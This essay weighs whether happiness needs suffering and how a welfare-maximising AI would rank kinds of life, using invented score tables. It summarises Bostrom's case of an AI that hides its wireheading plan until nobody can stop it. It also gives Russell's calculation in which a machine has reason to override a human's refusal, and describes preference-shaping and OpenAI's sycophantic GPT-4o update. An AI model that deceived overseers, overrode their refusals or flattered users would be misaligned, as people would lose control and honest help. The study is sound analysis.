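Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, describe a Scottish woman of 66 who needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after hand surgery that is normally very painful. Newspapers later identified her as Jo Cameron. She had already had a severely worn hip replaced, though it had caused her no pain. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh. Very hot chilli peppers gave her a pleasant glow in the mouth.

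She also reported almost no anxiety. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Her doctors found her talkative, happy and optimistic. But she often forgot a word in the middle of a sentence, or where she had put her keys.

The researchers traced this to two genetic changes. One is a common variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other is a small missing stretch of DNA near the FAAH gene. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four other people, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son, who has the missing stretch but not the variant, is less sensitive to pain than most people but more sensitive than his mother. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*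 (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) investigated the mechanism further. Drugs that block FAAH have so far had disappointing results in trials.

Cameron is a counterexample to the claim that no human being can be happy without a normal share of pain and anxiety. She is also evidence against the strict version of the contrast claim, which implies that her pleasures should have been faint. But she doesn't refute the claim that happiness needs *some* suffering, because morphine made her vomit for two days and she has presumably had sad times. Refuting that claim would take somebody who had never suffered at all, and no such adult is on record.

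One case also can't establish that other people would do well with her genes. She might have been cheerful anyway, and someone with the same mutations and worse luck might have died of an unnoticed infection at twenty. Habib and colleagues think there are probably other people like her whom doctors have never noticed, and these people may be less happy or less healthy. Losing a bad feeling can also have drawbacks, as with the patients who felt no regret after brain damage but lost money at the two wheels.

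We also learn little about virtue from her case. Staying calm in a road accident is useful, but it wasn't obviously brave if she felt no fear. A eudaimonist might say she lacks opportunities for courage that the rest of us have, but it would be strange to feel sorry for her because of that.

### Gradients of pleasure

David Pearce, a British philosopher, goes much further. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) he proposes using genetic engineering and other technology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He would replace pain with dips in pleasure, the "gradients of bliss" that Tomasik discusses. He doesn't want everyone to be equally blissful all the time, because people would then have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

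Suppose our feelings now range from −10, for agony, to +10, for ecstasy. Pearce would like our descendants' feelings to stay above zero. Touching a hot stove might take someone from +9 to +2, and she would move her hand to get back to +9.

Pearce wants to keep the warning and change how it feels, so the Pakistani children, who had lost the warning and had nothing in its place, are not evidence against his proposal. Brand's gloves are a stronger objection, because his patients ignored a painless signal whenever they were busy, even though they didn't want to lose their fingers. Pearce can reply that ignoring a tone in the ear doesn't make anyone feel worse, while a fall from +9 to +2 would be a real loss. But people often accept a loss of pleasure to finish a job, as when they leave a party early to work. Whether someone feeling +2 would drop the pan as quickly as someone in agony depends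 on how motivation works in human brains, and no one has tested it.

Cameron's life supports half of the proposal, because it shows that a person can have very little pain or anxiety and still marry, bring up children and enjoy herself. But nothing in her doctors' account suggests that a drop in pleasure warned her of danger. She relied on smell instead, and had no warning of the problem with her hip.

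People might also get used to the new scale, so that if +2 were the worst anyone ever felt, it would come to feel like −5. In the experiment by Leknes and colleagues, the same heat felt pleasant or unpleasant depending on the alternative. Cameron's case is mild evidence against such adaptation, since her doctors don't describe her as tormented by small annoyances. The volunteers' reaction may also depend on having known real pain, in which case people born with Pearce's scale might never learn to mind +2 in that way.

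Pearce has also suggested a more modest first step, in which prospective parents choose versions of SCN9A that make a child less sensitive to pain but still able to feel it. People already differ widely in how much things hurt, so this would only move a child towards the less sensitive end of the present range. Her parents would still have to weigh the benefit of milder pain throughout her life against the risk that she ignores a problem, such as a toothache, until it causes lasting damage.

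## What an AI that maximises welfare would choose

Parents who chose how much their daughter's toothaches hurt would be deciding for one person, but an AI that maximised human welfare would make such decisions for everyone, using whatever definition of welfare its designers had given it. If that definition left out something important, a more capable AI would do more damage, because it would be better at scoring well by the definition without providing what was missing.

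In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. She has to translate "happiness" into a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that the AI can pick the action with the highest expected number.

An extract from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, shows how this could go wrong. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by answering his questions well, being good company and earning him money. Once it is clever enough, it realises that electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would work better. If somebody could still stop it, it may hide the idea until nobody can.

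More careful wording might not help. A summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives Bostrom's other examples. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into smiles. If its designers ruled out interfering with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

An AI that clever would surely know that nobody meant this, but knowing what the sponsor meant doesn't change the goal that Bostrom's AI acts on. Hedonists who think happiness is a pleasant quality of experience can't complain that the AI has misunderstood happiness either, because the electrodes give the sponsor a great deal of it.

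### Three lives and a formula

Suppose an AI can give everyone one of three kinds of life. In a life of constant stimulation, electrodes keep people in bliss and they do nothing else. In a sheltered life, the AI steers people away from anything likely to hurt, so nobody climbs mountains or opens restaurants. In an open life, people do as they like and live with the results. The scores below are invented, and "achievement" stands for everything besides pleasure that a eudaimonist would count towards welfare.

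| Policy | Pleasure | Suffering | Achievement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Constant stimulation | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B. Sheltered life | 70 | 5 | 20 | 65 + 20*w* |
| C. Open life | 60 | 25 | 60 | 35 + 60*w* |

The last column comes from the formula

$$V = P - S + wH$$

where $P$ is pleasure, $S$ is suffering, $H$ is achievement, and $w$ is how much a unit of achievement is worth compared with a unit of pleasure.

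If only pleasure and suffering matter, $w$ is zero, and constant stimulation scores 100 against the open life's 35. The open life scores higher once $35 + 60w$ exceeds 100, at about $w = 1.08$. So if the designers raised $w$ from 1.07 to 1.09, the AI would switch from giving everyone electrodes to giving them to nobody.

The AI never chooses the sheltered life, because that life beats the open life only if $w$ is below 0.75 and beats constant stimulation only if $w$ is above 1.75. A better compromise would be for people to spend a third of their time in the open life and the rest on electrodes. They would get the same 20 units of achievement, and their pleasure minus suffering would be 78 instead of 65. If sheltered people had 90 units of pleasure, however, the AI would choose their life for any $w$ between 0.75 and 1.25.

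The AI's choice also depends on what it counts as enjoyment. Suppose enjoyment is an attitude, such as being pleased that something is the case. Electrodes might then make a man pleased that he has proved a theorem when he has proved nothing. If the AI counts such mistaken pleasure at a third of its strength, the value of constant stimulation falls from 100 to 33. The AI then chooses the sheltered life even if $w$ is zero, and the open life once $w$ passes 0.75.

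The choice also depends on how the AI defines suffering. Much of the unpleasantness in the open life may be like the climber's burning forearms, which she doesn't want to stop feeling. If 15 of the 25 units are of that kind, an AI that used Brady's definition would count only the other 10. The open life would then be better than constant stimulation when $w$ is above 0.83, instead of 1.08.

### The same achievements with less pain

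A capable AI might find a fourth option, in which people could still attempt hard things, but the AI would cure their migraines, catch climbers who fell and tell beginners what was wrong with a lease. If this supported life (D) has 60 units of pleasure, 5 of suffering and 58 of achievement, its value is $55 + 58w$.

The supported life is better than constant stimulation when $w$ is above 0.78, and better than the open life when $w$ is below 10. Anyone who preferred the open life would have to think one unit of achievement was worth ten units of suffering.

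Suppose $w$ is 2. With only the first three policies available, the AI would choose the open life and accept its 25 units of suffering, because sheltering people from it would reduce their achievement too much. Once the AI could offer the supported life, it would remove 20 of those units. We should expect this if suffering is mostly a means. An AI that was better at finding substitutes for suffering would have reason to keep less of it.

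The supported life still has 2 fewer units of achievement than the open life. The missing units might be the ultramarathons, or whatever else people can't achieve without suffering.

### Credit for suffering overcome

Hick and some readers of Nietzsche would say that this leaves out the value of overcoming suffering. To include it, we can give a credit of $k$ for each unit of suffering that people overcome. If they overcome all of it, the open life is worth $35 + 60w + 25k$ and the supported life $55 + 58w + 5k$. The open life is better when

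$$k > 1 - \frac{w}{10}.$$

With $w$ at 2, the AI chooses the open life if the credit is above 0.8. At 0.9, for example, the open life scores 177.5 and the supported life 175.5. Each unit of suffering still lowers the score, because it subtracts 1 and adds back only 0.9. The AI accepts 20 more units of suffering, which lower the score by 2 overall, because the extra achievement that comes with them adds 4.

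If $k$ is more than 1, overcoming suffering adds more value than the suffering takes away. At 1.2, another thousand units of suffering that people overcome add 200 to the total. The AI then has a reason to create suffering, perhaps by designing diseases just mild enough for people to recover from. Hurka's rule that an attitude is always worth less than its object works much like keeping $k$ below 1. Someone who thinks the good of having gained patience through hardship outweighs the badness of the hardship has set $k$ above 1, at least for that hardship.

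Capping the credit would still leave the AI with a reason to cause suffering. If $k$ is 1.2 for the first 30 units of each person's suffering and zero after that, the AI has reason to bring everyone up to 30, which means inflicting another 25 on a woman who has suffered only 5. Making the credit shrink gradually doesn't help much either. If overcoming $s$ units of suffering brings a credit of $10\sqrt{s}$, the AI would aim for exactly 25 units per person, because each further unit reduces welfare by more than the credit it adds.

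Most people would be appalled if an AI gave a lucky woman shingles to complete her quota. Hardly anyone would be glad to hear that she had developed shingles by chance, either, so their objection is probably not just that the AI did it on purpose. This suggests that few people really believe in a $k$ above 1.

Another fix is to count hardship as valuable only when people choose it, which would include the last ten miles of a race but not shingles. In a 2022 conversation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a hedonist called Johannes makes a similar concession to a sceptical friend, accepting that people may have bad experiences they want for a good reason, provided they understand what they are doing.

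This is more attractive, but an AI that earned credit for chosen hardship would have reason to get people to choose it. It could make ultramarathons fashionable or let easier activities become dull. To prevent this, its designers would have to withhold credit for choices the AI had influenced, and a powerful AI would influence nearly all choices. It seems better to give no separate credit for hardship and let people run if they want to. The runner's endurance already counts as an achievement, so crediting her suffering as well would count the same thing twice.

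### Joy without discovery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, rejects the idea that only happiness matters. In his 2007 essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls the futurist Greg Stock telling him that pills would one day provide the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than real research. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

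He thinks a discovery has its full value only if someone really discovers something and also enjoys it. He sees no value in achievement without experience, such as a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a locked room where nobody ever sees them.

Multiplying comes closer to this view than the formula above, in which achievement adds value whether or not anyone enjoys it. If the value of a life is $(P - S) \times H$, constant stimulation scores 0, the sheltered life 1,300, the open life 2,100 and the supported life 3,190. The AI then chooses the supported life, and nobody has to set $w$.

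*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) considers a similar idea on a larger scale, that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, so that a very low score on one can make the whole value very low. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* suggests something similar. It names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value.

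Strictly multiplying enjoyment by achievement goes too far. A sick child who laughs at a puppet show may not be achieving anything, which would make the product zero, but her laughter is worth something. Yudkowsky says only that *full* value requires both, so he could accept a formula that adds the two and gives a bonus when they occur together.

### Challenge without misery

In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a future where machines do all the work and people play computer games. The games take effort, so someone writes programs to help with the difficult parts. In the end, people stare at a screen showing that they have won. He concludes that we should eliminate low-quality work to make room for better work, rather than eliminate all work.

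Maximising welfare doesn't require keeping problems around for people to solve. Suppose someone could spend twenty years finding a cure for cancer, learning a great deal and making friends along the way, but an alien offers her the cure now for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky thinks she should take it at once, because the suffering of a single patient outweighs any fun she could have solving the problem herself. Some goals matter only for their outcome, but others, such as running a good race, are worth pursuing for the activity itself. In a race, it matters that the other runners are real and that you could lose.

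*Serious Stories*, which Yudkowsky wrote soon afterwards, is about pain. Nearly all the great stories are tragedies, yet hardly anyone would want to live in one. Yudkowsky suspects that stories need people to strive for something but may not need them to be hurt. He thinks Pearce is probably right that technology could abolish suffering, and wonders whether there is any good reason not to.

Yudkowsky suggests that one alternative is to remove only the pain that grinds people down, and to make people more resilient. They would still suffer broken legs and heartbreak, but suffering would no longer destroy anyone. This sounds much like the supported life. The idea appeals to him, but he admits that this may just be because it is a smaller change from what he knows. A child who grew up in such a world might think that heartbreak should go too. Yudkowsky ends the essay undecided.

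His worry about the child is a good one. If each generation would remove the worst pain it knows, the amount of pain that seems right to keep depends on how much people start with, which is a typical sign of status quo bias.

### When the AI does everything better

The supported life assumes that people can still achieve things with a superhuman AI around. Bostrom later came to doubt this. *Book Review*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten about his book *Deep Utopia*, explains that most earlier utopias were "shallow" ones where people still faced scarcity and sickness but dealt with them more fairly. *Deep Utopia* instead considers a "solved world" where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose and people can change human nature as they like.

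Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* describes a future in which machines do all the jobs. Bostrom thinks this is a fairly superficial problem, since people could learn to live for conversation, sport and the arts. (Agatonović (2025) is more worried, because people have traditionally realised themselves through work.) But there would also be no point in exercising, because tiny robots could keep you fit while you slept, or in studying, because an AI could edit the knowledge into your brain.

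If an achievement counts only when it does some good that wouldn't have happened otherwise, a very capable AI makes everyone's achievements worth less. If it halves their value, the open life beats constant stimulation only if $w$ is above 2.17, and the supported life beats it only if $w$ is above 1.55. The AI's competence would therefore strengthen the case for constant stimulation. An AI that valued this kind of achievement might hold back and leave some real work to people. That would be fine for gardening, but it would be monstrous to leave children sick with leukaemia so that doctors could feel useful, as Yudkowsky's example about the cancer cure illustrates.

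Bostrom offers two other solutions. The first is what he calls artificial purpose, in which an AI sets people engaging challenges, much like the games that occupy the utopians in Suits's book. Meeting these challenges could be a real achievement on Bradford's account, because she thinks the value of an achievement comes mostly from the effort. The second is to deny that a meaningful life must produce any good. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks it must, but Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists. People would have more opportunity to do that in a solved world than they do now.

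Bostrom also suggests that the pleasure and beauty of such a life might make up for having less meaning. Hammerton replies that we can't tell without an account of how to weigh these against meaning, and that Bostrom doesn't provide one. In the formula above, this leaves $w$ unspecified.

### A student's bad lease

The same method works for regret. Suppose one of the cook's students is about to sign a bad lease on a café. An AI could let her sign, wait until the café fails, and then erase her memory of the episode. It could also stop her from signing, explain the worst clause and leave the decision to her, or say nothing. In this table, suffering includes regret, and the scores are again invented.

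| Policy | Pleasure | Suffering | Achievement | Value | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the memory | 60 | 0 | 10 | 60 + 10*w* | below 0.2 |
| Prevent the choice | 60 | 2 | 20 | 58 + 20*w* | 0.2 to 0.39 |
| Explain, then let her choose | 55 | 8 | 48 | 47 + 48*w* | 0.39 to 8.5 |
| Say nothing | 50 | 20 | 50 | 30 + 50*w* | above 8.5 |

A strictly hedonist AI would erase the student's memory of her miserable winter. With the brain editing that Hammerton describes, it could also give her a knowledge of leases so that she didn't make the same mistake again. But she would no longer know what had happened to her. If she had borrowed money from her brother, she wouldn't understand why he had become cool towards her. For the driver who hit the cyclist, erasure would be much worse than the pill against remorse, because he would no longer know that he owed her anything. Yudkowsky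 says he wouldn't enter a simulated world even if he could take a pill to forget that it was simulated, and the same concern for what is really happening counts against erasing memories.

Jason, the friend who argues with Johannes, calls prevention "disrespectful and presumptuous", and asks what is wrong with making a mistake and learning never to do it again. Often nothing is wrong, if the person survives the mistake and nobody else suffers for it. The complaint is reasonable about a café, but would be less so about a teenager who wants to ride a motorbike on ice.

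Explaining works only if people listen, and Brand's leprosy patients often ignored a warning when they were busy. So an AI that gave weight to both suffering and achievement would treat different risks differently. For example, it would explain the terms of a lease, but it might lock bleach away rather than rely on a warning.

### Why "they will not regret it" is an unsafe test

An AI that followed a simpler rule, choosing whatever people won't regret later, could choose some terrible policies, even though the rule sounds modest because it seems to let people judge for themselves.

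A person whose memory the AI has erased doesn't regret what she has forgotten, and someone kept happy by electrodes won't regret them either. A commenter on *High Challenge* points out that people who felt pure pleasure even for a short while wouldn't want it to stop. Another replies that people wouldn't object either if someone replaced their brains with jelly. Painlessly exterminating humanity would also leave nobody to regret it. Johannes says he can't see what would be wrong with doing that and replacing us with happier beings, although he would personally prefer a world where people change only if they want to.

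The rule also fails in more ordinary cases, because a policy can change what people love. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to encourage couples in a town to have children at eighteen or at thirty. Wallace's affirmation dynamic implies that few parents will regret the timing either way, even if the younger ones have much harder lives. Harman's objection to one girl's reasoning applies equally to an AI that follows the rule.

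A planner that searches for policies with little regret does more harm than a girl who reasons badly once. It would favour policies that prevent regret by creating attachments. For example, getting people to have children early is an effective way to stop them wishing for a different past. The planner would also discourage education, because people who know more about the lives they might have led have more to regret.

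Asking people beforehand avoids some of this. A well-informed couple aged eighteen can say whether they want a child now, before they have one to love. But nobody can ask a baby whether he would like to learn to read, and his parents can't wait for his permission. So an AI can't ignore later approval completely, but it should at least disregard any approval it would get no matter what it did.

### An AI that doesn't know what people want

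Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks it is a mistake to give a powerful machine a fixed goal. He proposes three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from how people behave.

Preferences are not the same as welfare. Russell's machine would let a woman struggle if she wanted to, even if she would be happier otherwise. It also couldn't assume that everything she did reflected her preferences. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose.

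The machine's uncertainty about a man's $w$ gives it a reason to ask him. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a $w$ of 0 and a $w$ of 2. If it can't find out which is right, it can use the average, 1, and the best choice is the supported life, with an expected value of 113. If it can find out first, it will give him constant stimulation (100) in one case and the supported life (171) in the other, for an average of 135.5. Asking him is therefore worth up to 22.5 units. Russell makes the general point that a machine can replace its uncertainty with an average only when no more evidence is available.

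Uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it has a plan that it thinks has a 70% chance of being worth 50 to someone and a 30% chance of being worth −50. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

$$0.7 \times 50 - 0.3 \times 50 = 20.$$

If the machine lets her stop the plan, and she stops it only when it is bad for her, the expected value rises to $0.7 \times 50 = 35$. If the machine were certain the plan was good, letting her stop it would add no expected value.

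This depends on her knowing what is good for her. If the machine estimates that she would mistakenly stop half of the good plans, letting her decide is worth only $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 50 = 17.5$. That is less than the 20 from going ahead without her, so the machine would have reason to do so. This makes it risky to build a machine that treats people's refusals as bias.

People's preferences also change, and Russell asks whether the machine should serve the ones they have today or the ones they will have in ten or fifteen years. He warns that a machine could gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A girl who wants to be a great cellist is hard to satisfy, but if a machine could gently turn her into someone who wants only to watch cartoons, it could give her everything she wanted. Russell says social media algorithms already do something similar when they make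 people's clicks more predictable. He thinks machines must have no incentive to change people in this way, but he considers this an unsolved problem. Forbidding all influence wouldn't work, since anything that teaches a child will change what she wants.

Russell worries that, even if the machines behave well, people could become "lotus eaters" who grow feebler as machines run everything for them. The machines might detect this and help less. But because effort is tiring, people might then build machines that help slightly more than is good for them.

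### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can say that this caution comes from an unwillingness to accept the right answer. Constant stimulation has the most pleasure and no suffering, and perhaps people recoil from it only because they are used to something else. We can reverse the question, as with the experience machine. If everyone had been in bliss for a thousand years and somebody proposed giving it up for work, friendship, toothache and funerals, it is hard to believe that many would vote for the change. The hedonist can add that nobody has ever felt anything like 100 units of pleasure for a whole day, so we are turning down something we can't imagine.

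The last point is a good one, but the imagined vote doesn't settle much, because people on electrodes might refuse to leave no matter what they were missing. Bias also doesn't fully explain why people object. They happily accept anaesthetics, central heating and vaccines, which also changed how much people suffer. They dislike constant stimulation mostly because they would lose their friends and have nothing to do, which are the things hedonists and their opponents disagree about.

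If an AI can't settle the disagreement, it could give each theory some weight. Suppose it thinks hedonism, with a $w$ of 0, has a probability of $p$, and otherwise $w$ is 2. If it chooses the supported life and hedonism is true, people lose 45 units compared with constant stimulation. If it chooses constant stimulation and hedonism is false, they lose 71 units compared with the supported life. So the supported life has the higher expected value when

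$$45p < 71(1 - p),$$

that is, when $p$ is below about 0.61. An AI that was 60% sure of hedonism would still leave people their work and friends.

This calculation assumes that a unit of value is the same size in both theories. A hedonist might insist that pleasure matters ten times as much in his theory as in the other. In that case the loss of 45 becomes 450, and a 14% chance that hedonism is true is enough to justify the electrodes. Philosophers have suggested several ways to put theories on a common scale, but none is generally accepted, and an AI that used the wrong one could make a serious mistake even if its arithmetic were correct.

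A better reason for caution is that people can move from the supported life to constant stimulation, but hardly anyone would want to move back. If hedonism is true, each person loses 45 units for as long as the AI waits, but if it is false, switching everyone could lose 71 units permanently. So it seems wise to begin with the supported life and let some people choose electrodes later. Even then, the AI would have to decide who was fit to choose. It could reasonably make a nineteen-year-old man wait if he asked for electrodes the week after his girlfriend left him.

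## What assistants tuned to please or to help people have done

No company has deployed an AI that maximises welfare. Today's chatbots can't attach anybody to electrodes or catch a falling climber, so we can't learn from their record which kind of life a maximiser would choose. But developers train them partly on whether users like their answers, which is a rough measure of enjoyment. We can therefore get some idea from the record of whether an assistant that pleases people in the moment also does them good later.

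OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. A model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends a lot on how much weight the company gives to users' approval.

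### An update that people liked

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model many of them used. One change was a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

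OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

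OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, but Harman's warning about later gladness also applies here. A man talked into leaving his job by a chatbot may be satisfied with the advice for years because he never finds out how the job would have gone.

OpenAI was investigating itself, and it gave only an early assessment of several changes it had made together, with no figures for how many people had followed bad advice. But its account is good evidence that users can approve of an assistant that is bad for them. It is not evidence that people need to suffer, because the flattery didn't spare anyone a useful pain. For example, a man whose chatbot encourages his anger at his brother may enjoy the conversation and then be miserable for a year.

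### Three weeks of agreement

A better test would randomly assign people to a flattering assistant and follow them over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of Americans who discussed personal problems with versions of GPT-4o. The longest study assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging version, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to have twelve conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

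People who used the flattering version felt better and more understood after their conversations than people who used the other versions. But over the three weeks, they rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version. The difference is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person in the flattering group was about as satisfied as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

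Contrast with the chatbot may explain the lower satisfaction. People who used the neutral version felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. With the flattering version, the gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the narrower gap accounts for 41% of the lower satisfaction, although this kind of estimate can't prove causation. In the experiment by Leknes and colleagues, moderate heat felt pleasant when people had expected something worse. Here, ordinary friends may have seemed slightly disappointing compared with a flattering chatbot that was easier to deal with.

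One of the shorter studies had a similar result. After a single conversation with the flattering version, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem. They also felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough.

It is less clear that anyone was worse off overall. The three versions did not differ in their effects on people's general mood, so a hedonist might see a few pleasant conversations and no harm. A eudaimonist would care more about the friendships, but these may not have changed, since people didn't report feeling less understood by others. Three weeks is also a short time for a friendship to change. The researchers made the neutral version by removing affirming language from its replies in a second step, which may also have removed some warmth. If so, the experiment did not test the effect of agreement alone.

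Most of what the flattering version took away was effort. Explaining a quarrel to a friend who keeps interrupting is tiring, but few people would call it suffering.

### Practising with the answers to hand

Effort is easier to study in school, because exams measure what it produces. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students, who were in Turkey according to Knowledge at Wharton. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers first went over an earlier lesson with the whole class. The researchers then randomly assigned classrooms to practise with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor or without AI. The students had four 90-minute practice sessions, each on a different topic, and afterwards took a test without help.

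The ordinary chatbot, GPT Base, worked much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor used the same model, but teachers had contributed to its instructions, and it gave hints instead of just giving answers.

| Practised with | Grades in practice, compared with no AI | Grades in the later test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

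If a student would have scored 60 in the test after practising alone, a fall of 17% would leave her with about 50. Bastani and colleagues say that students used GPT Base as a crutch. The students don't seem to have noticed the harm, since Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that those who had AI help were too optimistic about their learning. A developer who relied on their ratings of the chatbot might have concluded that it was a good teacher.

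This supports the idea that people learn by working things out for themselves. But the students with GPT Tutor got far more practice problems right, and they did no worse on the test than students who had only their books. They did no better either, as PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* notes, so the hints prevented a loss without adding anything measurable. Some of the struggle in ordinary practice apparently did no good. A student who spends twenty minutes on an equation with no idea how to begin is working less usefully than one who gets a hint after five.

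Other experiments suggest that the design of the help matters more than whether a machine provides it. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those given maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those given no help improved by 1.85%. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* concludes that AI can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if its designers stop it from giving answers and have it ask about strategy.

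The Turkish students would be evidence in favour of suffering only if those who learned more had also suffered more. The published results compare grades, not distress, and nothing in them suggests that children who dread maths learn more because of it. If GPT Tutor made practice less miserable as well as more successful, it was a modest version of the supported life, in which people keep their achievements and lose some of the pain.

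### Scoring assistants on flourishing

If approval is a poor target, developers could aim for human flourishing instead. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) scored 28 language models on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three quarters of its 1,229 questions have a correct answer, and many of these come from tests of subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The rest ask for advice, and other language models judge the replies on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user can act on the reply. A harmful reply gets zero.

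The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores together and takes the seventh root:

$$F = (d_1 \times d_2 \times \dots \times d_7)^{1/7}$$

The geometric mean penalizes uneven scores. With two dimensions, scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30. Multiplying enjoyment by achievement is much the same idea.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72. The target was 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". The score also depends on which dimensions are included. Six of the seven come from work by Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. The seventh, faith, was added because of research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Gloo, the company that directed the project, helped develop the measure. VanderWeele regarded a religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not as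 one of its main components. OpenAI's model scored only 43 on faith, and without that dimension its overall score would have been 78.

This scheme does not list suffering separately. Suffering can appear as unhappiness, poor health or worry about money, all of which the scheme treats as bad. The closest it comes to describing a useful hardship is its definition of character, which includes giving up some happiness now for greater happiness later, a trade a hedonist would also approve of.

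A greater weakness is that the benchmark scores replies, not what happens to the people who receive them. A model could answer anatomy questions correctly, give sensible advice in a test and still spend a month agreeing with everything a lonely user told it. The scoring might even discourage good teaching, because a reply that avoids answering gets the same zero as a harmful one. A model that told a student to try the problem herself first could lose marks.

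In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who come from several universities and from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, say they think AI safety research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness. Drawing on neuroscience, they describe flourishing as more than pleasure or the absence of distress, so a person could flourish while in pain. They propose no single score for everyone because they want users and communities to decide what an assistant should aim at. This is fairer than letting a company decide, but it doesn't tell a designer how much distress a given achievement is worth.

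In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose measuring physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They would judge an AI system by how much it adds to these compared with what would have happened without it, weighed against its costs and risks. Two of the three work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and the third at WTW, an advisory company. They write that the public should have a say in the final specification, that nobody has yet calibrated the weights, and that their measure is not ready to serve as an AI's reward.

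Their most interesting rule is that gains in one kind of well-being must not hide serious losses in another. The formula that gives achievement a weight $w$ has no such rule, so enough achievement can outweigh any suffering. But the rule's effect depends on the period it covers. A medical student may be wretched for a whole exam term and then glad of her career for forty years. An AI that applied the rule to each month might keep her out of medicine, while one that applied it only to whole lives would allow a great deal of misery along the way.

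Ruan and colleagues also defend some friction between people. In one of their examples, Bill moves to Palo Alto for Alice's career, although he would rather stay in New York. They cite research that links willingness to make such sacrifices with well-being in couples. But happy couples may just be more willing to make sacrifices. Alice would presumably also have been glad to find an equally good job in New York. The sacrifice shows Bill's love, but he could come to regret the move, and that regret would not add to his love.

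They also mention one case of real suffering. A woman in love with ChatGPT told the *New York Times* that her companion lost its memory of her after every 30,000 words, about once a week. Each time, she grieved and cried with her friends as if after a breakup. Given how she felt, her grief may have been as fitting as any other. But a larger memory would have prevented it, and it is hard to think of anything valuable she would have lost.

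### What the companies say they want

A company can also try to give an assistant good principles and leave particular cases to its judgment. OpenAI says that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. After the 2025 update, OpenAI also promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when users like the new version. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from Google DeepMind, argues that relationships with assistants should benefit people, preserve their autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement.

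Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude says the company wants "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". This is close to the eudaimonic view, applied to the assistant's own character. A company can try to measure its users' long-term satisfaction, but a virtuous assistant would have to work out for itself what was good for them. Neither aim determines how much discomfort an assistant should accept on a user's behalf.

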